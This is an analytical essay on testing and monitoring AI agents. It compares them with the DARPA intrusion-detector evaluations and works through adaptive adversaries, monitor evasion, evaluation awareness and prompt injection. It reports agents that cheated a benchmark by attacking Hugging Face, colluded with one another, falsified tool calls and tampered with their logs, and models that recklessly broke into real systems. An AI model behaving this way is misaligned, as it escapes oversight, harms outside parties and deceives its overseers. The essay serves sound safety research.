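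Agent benchmarks also contain an unrealistically high proportion of attacks, as the DARPA data did. Measuring the detection rate takes many bad runs, but precision and F1 scores from such a mix don't carry over to everyday use. The DARPA evaluations used a better measure, false alarms per day on realistic work, which remains informative however many attacks the organisers add.

The tests of intrusion detectors were also more independent than most tests of agent monitors. The detectors' designers didn't choose the attacks or score their own results, and by 2000 more than 90 sites had downloaded at least part of the 1998 data, which let outsiders find the flaws in the tests. Most results for agent monitors come from the people who built the monitor, the benchmark or both. One exception is Hall and Thompson's repetition of METR's tests, which was possible because METR had published its transcripts.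 Nobody outside OpenAI can check its monitoring results this way, because the tens of millions of runs behind them are private.

### Tests inside the developer

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, wants outsiders to examine monitors where they are in use. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state specific safety claims, and that independent evaluators with access like an employee's try to verify or disprove them. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) applies the idea to the monitors that watch a developer's own agents. It proposes six claims to test. The first three correspond closely to weaknesses in the older detectors and their tests.

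The first claim is that monitors cover every setting where the developer uses agents internally. Several of the 1999 systems missed attacks because they didn't read the relevant traffic, and an outsider can't discover such gaps from a benchmark score. An evaluator inside the company could check a list of all the places agents run against a list of those that are monitored.

The second claim is that the monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, in which an agent operates on the developer's systems outside the developer's control. Unlike Lincoln Laboratory, the evaluators may be able to use real work as the background and count the false alarms it causes, but they would still need attacks. Apollo Research's *All Monitoring Papers* says that training and choosing monitors requires an almost unlimited supply of traces with reliable labels, from sources that keep up with changes in the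 agents. One method gives an agent a main task and a secret side task, so that the evaluators know for certain what it is trying to do. But these attacks are also synthetic, and AISI's range of 0.2% to 23% shows how much could depend on their design.

The third claim is that the monitors can be trusted. Trust was hardly an issue when an intrusion detector was a list of signatures, but developers often build monitors for AI agents from their own internal models, which could share the agents' faults.

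monika_j and Hobbhahn deliberately leave out sandboxes and other ways to contain an agent. They ask whether someone would notice an agent subverting its monitor, and whether the developer would then disclose it properly. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from a research centre on AI governance, separately recommends that embedded assessments cover the monitoring of internal agents. It also recommends that they run continuously, with detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would help with a problem that a single test can't solve: a result can go out of date as soon as the developer changes its model.

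Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a small first trial in which six Apollo staff will work inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether training encourages models to subvert their developer's controls, whether tests can bring out this behaviour, whether it happens during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Because the pilot focuses on subversion, it will provide little evidence about how well monitors detect misuse, prompt injection or honest mistakes.

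OpenAI has agreed to let Apollo Research publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should be able to learn what the evaluators couldn't examine as well as what they found. But unless OpenAI also releases some of the traces, other researchers won't be able to search the tests for hidden flaws the way Mahoney and Chan searched the DARPA data.

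## Adversaries who adapt to the monitor

AISI's tests showed that the same monitor can miss few attacks or many, depending on how researchers generate them. In deployment, attackers, whether people or models, choose the attacks, and those who learn which runs raise alarms can switch to runs that don't. The same monitor may then catch far less than it did in the test.

### Average and worst-case detection

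Let A be the set of all kinds of bad run, and let D(a) be the probability that the monitor flags a run of kind a. If kind a makes up a share w(a) of a test set, the test measures average detection:

D_avg = Σ w(a)D(a)

An adversary who can choose the kind of run faces worst-case detection instead:

D_worst = min D(a), over all a in A

The average depends on w, which comes from the designers of the test. For example, a test set might contain 60 runs of kind X, 30 of kind Y and 10 of kind Z, of which the monitor catches 99%, 90% and 20%. Average detection is then

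0.6 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.20 ≈ 88%

Worst-case detection is 20%, and the operator gets that rate once an adversary settles on Z.

The kind of bad run with the lowest detection rate isn't always the most dangerous, because some kinds do more harm than others. If X and Y each do 100 units of harm and Z does 1, the expected undetected harm, h(a)(1 − D(a)), is 1 for X, 10 for Y and 0.8 for Z. An adversary who wants to do harm would choose Y, so the operator should improve detection of Y first.

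Testers can't measure worst-case detection directly, because the worst case may be a kind of run that nobody has thought of. The lowest detection rate they find is only an upper limit on the worst-case rate. The operator can make the monitor more sensitive, but this also raises more false alarms. *Optimal Thresholds for Intrusion Detection Systems* treats the choice of sensitivity as a contest with a strategic attacker, who picks targets to maximise losses and minimise the chance of detection.

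An adversary can also choose when to act. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an evaluator who certifies a system after a finite test and then stops checking it. The adversary does nothing until certification, so the evaluator's observations are exactly what a system under no attack would produce. No statistical test can separate the two. If an unattacked system passes with probability at least 1 − γ, the attacked one does too, and over the next H runs the expected number of extra violations is at least

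H(v − p)(1 − γ)

Here p is the violation rate without an attack and v is the rate during one. With 1,000 runs, p = 1%, v = 50% and a 95% chance of passing, an attack adds about 466 violations. A stricter test lowers this figure only if it also makes unattacked systems less likely to pass.

The remedy is to keep monitoring after certification and to be able to withdraw permission. In one of Singh's experiments, this reduced violations from 12.00 to 3.81 per 24 assigned tasks, even though the adversary could see the monitor's rule and its running score. The agent also completed fewer tasks. Singh's monitor counts violations without assigning causes, so this defence works without diagnosis.

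### How far each cause can adapt

An agent that makes an honest mistake, such as confusing two similar addresses, isn't trying to avoid an alarm, so its mistakes change only when its model, tools or work change. A monitor's average detection rate on a large sample of real mistakes is therefore a fair guide to how well it will detect future ones. Overeager agents are less predictable, because an agent that meets a block may look for another way to finish the job. The severe evasion of monitoring that Zhang found in about 2% of coding sessions happened during ordinary work.

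A dishonest user who is caught can try again with a new account. If a monitor catches 90% of the user's attempts and the operator closes each account at the first alarm, the user has a 10% chance of success with one account. With five accounts, the chance of at least one success is 41% (1 − 0.9⁵), assuming that the attempts are independent and the operator doesn't connect the accounts. A user who learns from each failure will have a higher chance.

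CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested whether outsiders could hijack agents. Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, which uses the centre's earlier name, reports that average success rose from 57% to 80% when testers repeated each attack several times. If every attempt had had an independent 57% chance of success, three attempts would have raised the average to 92%. The agents must therefore have resisted some attacks consistently, and CAISI recommends reporting results for each task as well as the average. These tests measured the agents' own resistance, but repeated attempts also give an attacker more chances to get past a monitor.

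Someone who wants to plant instructions in an invoice can practise on another copy of a widely available agent. The manufacturer has no record of the failed attempts and may see only the finished version. In a public competition that CAISI helped to analyse, more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 models, and at least one attempt succeeded against each model. A few dozen fixed test cases can't represent that much practice. However, attackers who practise elsewhere learn little about the manufacturer's own rules, such as its list of approved recipients.

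A misaligned model can adapt only if it knows something about the monitor or if its training depended on the monitor's verdicts. That knowledge may have to be quite specific. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that telling agents they were being evaluated did not significantly change their behaviour, but telling them what the evaluation was testing changed it substantially. A false description shifted their performance in the opposite direction from a true one.

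Newer models may need less information. In a tentative experiment reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task on which models tend to cheat. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's fell only from 57% to 53%. The experiment used a single artificial task, and the added line nearly stated the test's purpose, so the finding doesn't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's result.

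Models may also infer that someone is testing them. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which Anthropic examined Claude Mythos 5.2's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, awareness of a test appeared to influence a decision the model made, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

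A model must also be able to use what it knows. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, describes tests in which researchers had models try to leave a simulated sandbox while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts that Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the result shows what the model could do on request but is little evidence of how often it would try unasked. The monitor still caught nearly all the attempts that required the most complex actions.

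### Separate tests for separate causes

A pooled detection rate can hide these differences. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real overeager actions, but pooling those results with the results on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out gives a miss rate of only 6.3%. The pooled rate also doesn't show what would happen if an attacker learned which attempts get through.

A monitor can raise alarms without identifying the causes of bad behavior, but its testers still need to separate them because they require different tests. The testers don't have to diagnose anything, because they know the cause of each bad run they produce.

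| Cause | What it can respond to | A suitable test |
|---|---|---|
| Honest mistake | Nothing | Average detection on many real mistakes |
| Misuse or jailbreak | Blocks and refusals that the user sees | People who try repeatedly, from several accounts |
| Prompt injection | The results of rehearsals on other agents | Planted text that testers have refined on a copy of the agent |
| Misalignment | What the model knows about the monitor, and any verdicts used in its training | The same tasks with and without information about the monitor |

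Anthropic did some of this before it made auto mode the default. The company says it commissioned attacks by its own staff and by outsiders, evaluated prompt injection separately, and compared the classifier with paid participants who approved actions by hand. Simon Willison, a software developer who reviewed the results, also treats accidental damage and prompt injection as separate safety problems, and worries more about injection.

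### Gaps in rules and in baselines

A specification fails when its rules don't cover a harmful action or when the monitor can't observe the action. An adversary who reads the rules can look for such gaps, but knowing a rule doesn't always help them evade it. If the manufacturer published its rule about approved recipients, a thief without an approved address still couldn't receive the supplier file by email. The gaps stay the same until someone edits the rules, so the operator can close each one when someone finds it. Sekar and colleagues describe a trade-off in which less effort on the specification means more missed attacks.

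A learned baseline misses harm that resembles routine work. An employee who has the agent send files to the bookkeeping firm every week knows what a normal request looks like without seeing the monitor's statistics. The baseline can also shift, either for innocent reasons or because an adversary's runs enter the training data. Someone who can only use the agent can't change a written rule this way.

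Researchers have evaded both kinds of detector. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of threats and defences, concludes that static monitoring is not enough against adversaries who adapt.

### Replies from defenders

Defenders can check many independent features of a run. Sekar and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it much harder to keep many statistics normal than a few. If three checks each miss 30% of attacks and fail independently, only 2.7% of attacks get past all three. When the attacker can choose the attack, however, the checks need to miss different kinds of attack. If one kind gets past all three, worst-case detection is no better than with one check.

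Anthropic tries to give its defences different blind spots. A separate probe scans what Claude Code reads and warns the agent about text that looks like an attempt to hijack it. The classifier never sees that text, so a planted instruction has to get past the probe and then produce an action that looks safe and authorised to the classifier. This design is a good reason to expect the combination to help, but the miss rates above measure only the classifier, so they don't show how much.

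Another response is to write rules about an action's effects instead of its appearance. Anthropic tells its classifier to judge real-world impact, so if the agent writes a program and then runs it, the classifier considers what the program would do. This helps because an agent can reword a command more easily than it can do the same harm without the same effect. For the manufacturer, the rule would be against letting suppliers' bank details reach anyone who shouldn't have them. It would be much harder to get round than a rule about the file's name, but it works only if the monitor can see where the details go.

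Operators can freeze a learned baseline so that new runs don't change what counts as normal until someone has reviewed those runs. But reviewing a detailed baseline may be unrealistic. Sekar and colleagues say their system learned so much that manual inspection "would not even be practical", and they count its ability to work without inspection as an advantage. A person could more easily review the short list of tool sequences that TraceAegis learns for an agent with a fixed workflow. For a general assistant, reviewers could probably check only the largest changes since the last frozen version.

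For misalignment, the most important response is to keep the monitor's verdicts out of training. If a developer penalises flagged runs, a model can earn a better score by behaving well or by misbehaving in ways the monitor misses. Alarms become rarer in both cases, so the developer can't tell from them which has happened. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes a training method that needs no verdicts and rewards a model for reasoning that is informative about its subsequent answer. The method made reasoning easier to monitor in three models whose reasoning had become less informative, one of them through training against a monitor.

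Keeping the monitor's verdicts out of training may not be enough. OpenAI's Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, found that a model can gain more control over what it writes in its reasoning through reinforcement learning, which rewards it for good results, or through training on text generated by other models. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also accepts in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) that training directly on a model's reasoning might improve safety enough to justify making that reasoning harder to monitor. A developer who does this can still keep a second monitor's verdicts out of training and use that monitor to check whether the first has stopped working.

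All of these defences need a trace that the agent can't alter. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents built on GPT-6 Astra tried to tamper with their own run records, although their reasoning remained transparent as they did so. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, written for METR, Rein (2026) says that current systems still seem relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, and that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and reasoning. He recommends that developers treat anything an agent writes as untrusted input, and protect the systems that record and display it as security-critical infrastructure.

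## Whether the cause can be recovered from the record

A log that the agent can't alter is a reliable record of what the agent did, but it may not show why. The case for diagnosis depends on being able to find the cause. If the manufacturer can't tell whether a planted instruction or a misaligned model caused the behavior, knowing that the two need different remedies doesn't help.

### Intention and the trace

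In 2025, researchers at AISI considered how to build a classifier for intentional misalignment. The classifier would be a language model that picks out traces in which the agent knowingly broke its developer's rules of conduct. They argued that intentional misalignment depends on both the trace and the agent that produced it. Two agents might give the same wrong answers on a test of dangerous skills, one because it doesn't know the right answers and the other because it is hiding its ability. Their traces could be identical, though only the second agent is misaligned.

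The researchers give the example of an agent that writes code inside an AI company and uses a library function to query a database. The query must be sanitised first so that text from outside can't act as a command to the database. The function doesn't do this, but its documentation leaves that unclear. The agent notes in its reasoning that the function doesn't sanitise queries and that this is a great opportunity to escape. It then calls the function without sanitising the query, and the company deploys the vulnerable code.

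That remark in the trace makes the case clear. Without it, the tool calls would be the same, and the trace would look like the work of a programmer who misread some vague documentation.

As with an alarm, the strength of these calls as evidence of sabotage depends on how much more likely a saboteur is to make them than a well-meaning agent is. Suppose a saboteur would always leave the query unsanitised, and a well-meaning agent would forget to sanitise it once in 50 times. An unsanitised query in the trace then multiplies the odds of sabotage by 50. If the odds were 1 to 10,000 beforehand, they are now 1 to 200, so a mistake is still much more likely.

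This also makes the classifier hard to test. To find out what it misses, testers need traces that are intentionally misaligned but that it doesn't flag. They can try to make one by removing the incriminating reasoning, but the people who label the traces rely on the same evidence, so they can no longer tell whether the trace is misaligned or whether the classifier was wrong to pass it. The agent's real intent doesn't settle the matter either, because test traces usually come from a cooperative model following the testers' instructions.

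The researchers still think the category is useful for clear cases, such as agents that rewrite the code that scores them and can later report that this was against the rules. They treat "intention" as shorthand for predictions about what an agent would do in future, so evidence about intention can come from the agent's behaviour in other runs as well as from the trace being examined.

### A trial of such a classifier

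The researchers proposed setting the classifier's threshold so that it flags 0.1% of ordinary runs. Once the classifier is in use, its operator can set the threshold on real traffic and measure precision by reading every flagged trace. The detection rate is much harder to measure, because nobody can read the other 99.9%. The researchers estimated it from three collections of bad traces:

- real reward hacking from METR's MALT dataset
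- runs in which models misbehaved in scenarios designed to provoke them
- synthetic runs, in which the researchers told a model to do something harmful and then removed that instruction from the record

In a first trial, Claude Sonnet 4 rated how likely each trace was to be intentionally misaligned. The "ordinary" traces were about 3,000 chatbot conversations and agent transcripts. At a threshold that flagged three of them, the detection rate ranged from 0% to 85% depending on the kind of bad trace, and was 7% for real reward hacking. METR's monitors had caught far more in the same dataset, but with a much higher false alarm rate. The 7% figure was low partly because the threshold was strict. The ordinary traces included 26 known cases of reward hacking, so flagging only three traces meant missing at least 23 of those cases.

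The researchers then read 25 traces that the classifier flagged at a looser threshold of 1%. They judged that six showed intentional misalignment and five were false alarms, and they couldn't decide about the other 14. Most of these were users' jailbreaks, code with both harmful and harmless uses, or invented answers to a task. The trial was small and the researchers had barely refined the classifier's instructions, so a newer model would probably detect more. But a better classifier wouldn't remove the ambiguity that the researchers found in more than half of the flagged traces they read.

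### Alarms that leave the cause open

A monitor can avoid much of this difficulty by raising alarms without identifying the cause. In the 1999 DARPA evaluation of intrusion detectors, Lincoln Laboratory scored detection and identification separately. Besides their alerts, participants could also submit an identification of the attack, including its category, its name if it was a known attack, and the network addresses it came from. A system that misnamed an attack still got full credit for detecting it.

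Lippmann and colleagues give results for four high-performing systems that submitted all the optional information. The percentages below apply only to attacks that each system detected.

| System | Attacks detected, out of those in scope | Category correct | Name correct (known attacks only) | All source addresses correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert system 1 | 85 of 169 | 91% | 88% | 80% |
| Expert system 2 | 81 of 173 | 74% | 53% | 69% |
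| Data mining | 41 of 102 | 100% | 88% | 90% |
| File-system forensics | 15 of 27 | 87% | 69% | 73% |

Detecting attacks was harder than categorizing them. The first expert system correctly categorized about 77 attacks, which is 91% of those it detected but less than half of those in its scope.

The forensic system, which examined nightly records of a computer's files, was also better at finding when some attacks began. It detected eight attacks in which a user gained an administrator's powers, and for six of them its start time was within 15 seconds of the true one. The expert systems were more than a minute late for over 90% of the attacks of this kind that they detected, because they reported when the attacker gained those powers, not when the preparation began. A slower examination of different records can therefore add to the information an alarm provides.

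These results are encouraging for detecting first and diagnosing afterwards, but the systems identified techniques and origins, not motives. One category, "Data", did describe a goal, which was to take files that the security policy required to stay on the machine. It included users who were allowed to read the files and then emailed them out. But no system had to work out whether such a user was a thief or had misunderstood the policy. The laboratory also knew the right answers because it had launched the attacks itself, whereas nobody has such answers for an agent's intentions.

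OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a service for customers who build agents on its models. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and checks whether the agent is interpreting the user's instructions properly when the stakes are high, such as when it handles sensitive data or makes destructive changes. Despite the service's name, a flag means only that someone should review the agent's actions. OpenAI says a flag "does not establish" that the user broke a policy or that the agent acted against its instructions.

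The monitor can block a conversation from continuing if the customer's software connects in a way that lets OpenAI link later requests to the same conversation. With some other connections it can only send an alert, and it doesn't cover an older interface called Chat Completions. It runs alongside the agent and doesn't hold up each action, so a harmful action may be complete before the block takes effect, and the block doesn't undo it.

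OpenAI's alert contains at most a description of the type of concern, and even that may be missing, for example when the customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain no data. OpenAI tells customers to stop any further actions in the conversation, keep the relevant records, and have the responsible person compare what the agent did with what it was supposed to do. If the invoice agent set off such an alert, the manufacturer would have to find the planted text in its own copy of the invoice.

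### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into software through a specified flaw. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at OpenAI trying to find out why. They published their findings in August as METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

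The apparent motive was cheating. The benchmark's designers estimate that 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to complete in the intended way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for another way to get a passing score, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. METR thinks that stealing answers was a less important motive, because the agents had already worked out how to generate the codes they needed to submit. The agents believed that the scorer would also read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they didn't rely on these codes. OpenAI had no such check, and the codes alone would have earned a perfect score. An investigator who saw only the agents' actions would have had trouble explaining why they kept going after they could generate the codes.

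The agents recognised that the attack was out of scope and unethical, which points to misalignment. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Other causes may have contributed. The agents received assignments from one another, and METR says they may have taken these for instructions. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate with other agents in some situations. The agreed scope of the investigation did not cover whether that training was responsible, or how the behaviour arose more generally.

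The investigation took a great deal of work and produced only a partial answer. The team had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading, using about $400,000 worth of free computing credits. Its reliability was questionable because about 5% of the agents in the attack were copies of it. METR found that the model often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about, and couldn't rule out that the model had lied. For example, when an agent gave a malicious code change an innocuous description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the case, suggested that the first may have overstated its seriousness.

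The records were also imperfect, because agents had falsified tool calls in around 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small and obvious tests of this technique, but more skilful falsification would have been harder to notice.

The team also couldn't test its explanations on the model behind about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a reasonable way to contain the danger, but it meant the model couldn't be rerun. The Decoder reports that METR wants fuller investigations to examine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned remedies would fix the root causes. METR expects that such an investigation could take weeks or months.

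### Anthropic's changing diagnosis

Anthropic had access to its own models, and its diagnosis changed as it ran more experiments. On 30 July 2026, it disclosed that Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Anthropic had told the models they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected. In the statement Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said Claude had acted under the "false belief" that every system it could reach was part of the exercise. This made the incidents look like honest mistakes caused by a faulty setup.

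But a faulty connection can't explain every such incident. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that in AISI's separate incident with Mythos 5, the testers had given the model internet access on purpose.

In September, Anthropic withdrew part of its first account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on Claude's own statements about them. It now attributed the behaviour to two forms of misalignment: biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness in pursuit of the task.

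The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5, which published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Its reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model the same tool results, one at a time and without the earlier context, and they judged that 79% of the results probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly judged that it was dealing with real systems for only about 1% of its actions. It had the information but interpreted it differently once it had a plan to complete.

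The investigators also reran Mythos 5 and Claude Opus 4.7 from chosen points in the original traces, after changing the evidence the models saw. Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target.

| Model | What the investigators added | Reruns in which the model went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Nothing | About 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
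| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the system was live on the public internet | 0% by the original route |
| Opus 4.7 | Nothing | 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was real | 67% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice from the company's system that access was not permitted | 23%, nearly all of it only reading data |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |

When there were signs that the target was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged in 88% of reruns at the decision point in the table that it might be, up from about 11%, but went ahead just as often. Its stated belief in a simulation is therefore a poor explanation of its behaviour. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, so more evidence made little difference. It had assumed that it was allowed to attack, and it mostly stopped when it saw that it wasn't. The two incidents looked alike from outside, but the reruns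 suggest different causes and remedies.

A third model, an internal research model, broke into several systems and then stopped when it recognised a real company's name. When Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time, so someone who read only the original trace would have thought it more cautious than it was. In other reruns, the investigators gave the model an approved way to abandon the task after its assigned target had shut down, and it always took it within four turns. Part of the cause was therefore that the model could neither complete the exercise nor leave it.

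Anthropic also asked the models about their actions and examined their internal activity, but the results were less conclusive. Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question described the answers as private, compared with 13% otherwise. In 19% of the cases where the model's reasoning described the environment as simulated, a tool that translates internal activity into words produced text suggesting it was real. But the tool's translations can contain fabrications, and Anthropic treats them as weak evidence.

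Even with all these methods, Anthropic found no single root cause for the biased reasoning. Milder examples appeared in a few per cent of training episodes but didn't become more common as training went on, which suggests that the training wasn't directly rewarding them. More alignment training reduced the problem. The investigation therefore explains fairly well what influenced the models during the incidents, but much less well how they came to reason that way.

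Anthropic did not discover until August that an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had attacked outside systems in January. Its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed a set of runs with internet access. Anthropic has investigated this incident less thoroughly than the others. The model had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software prevented it from ending the task.

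### Evidence beyond the tool calls

To find out why the invoice agent sent the supplier file, the manufacturer would first need the agent's exact instructions. The ExploitGym instructions limited agents to the specified flaw, so the agents that attacked Hugging Face were plainly disobeying. None of the prompts in Anthropic's exercises listed which systems were in scope, which makes Opus 4.7's assumption easier to understand, though still reckless. Without the prompts, an investigator could mistake disobedience for a reckless assumption, or the reverse.

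The manufacturer would also need to know where each piece of text in the trace came from. The meaning of a line telling the agent to forward the file depends on whether the employee typed it or someone hid it in an invoice. Messages between agents need source labels too. The manufacturer should keep the invoice exactly as the agent read it, since a printed copy wouldn't show white text.

The agent's reasoning can reveal a motive that its actions don't, as it did in the Hugging Face attack, but it can also mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning and about 50% when it couldn't. With access to the reasoning, the monitor had accepted the claim that everything was simulated. In the internal research model's case, the reasoning helped. The monitor would probably have missed that incident if the model hadn't noticed the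 harm and written about it. An investigator should therefore check the reasoning against other evidence, and an operator may want at least one monitor that doesn't read it.

Reruns are the best way to check that testimony. The manufacturer could delete the hidden line from the invoice and run the agent again, perhaps 20 times, with its email going to a dummy server. If the agent sends the file in most runs with the line and in none without it, the line was the cause. If deleting the line makes no difference, the manufacturer could make the two similar addresses easier to tell apart, or remind the agent of the company's rule just before it sends the email. An agent that still sends the file after a clear reminder is probably not making an honest mistake.

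The same method helps with the unsanitised query. A commenter on the AISI researchers' argument suggested giving the agent several functions and changing which one is unsafe. Suppose the agent chooses the unsafe function in the original run and in two such reruns. With the earlier figures, and if a careless agent's errors are independent, the three runs multiply the odds of sabotage by 50³, or 125,000, so odds of 1 to 10,000 become 12.5 to 1 in favour. Changing the unsafe function makes independence more plausible, because an agent that wrongly trusted one particular function would not keep choosing the unsafe one.

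Reruns have limits too. They require access to the same version of the model, which METR didn't have, and a realistic copy of its surroundings. Anthropic used another Claude model to simulate some of the tool results, and warns that this may have affected the model's behaviour. It also started most reruns partway through a trace, so the model may have kept misbehaving partly because it had already started. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of reruns when Anthropic's reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing it read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier.

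Rare behaviour takes many reruns to find. If a model does something in 5.5% of runs, there is a 32% chance that it won't do it in any of 20 runs (0.945²⁰).

If the employee asked for the file to be sent, reruns could show that this request was enough to make the agent send it. But to learn whether the employee was stealing the supplier list or honestly believed that an auditor needed it, the manufacturer would have to question the employee and look into the bookkeeping firm.
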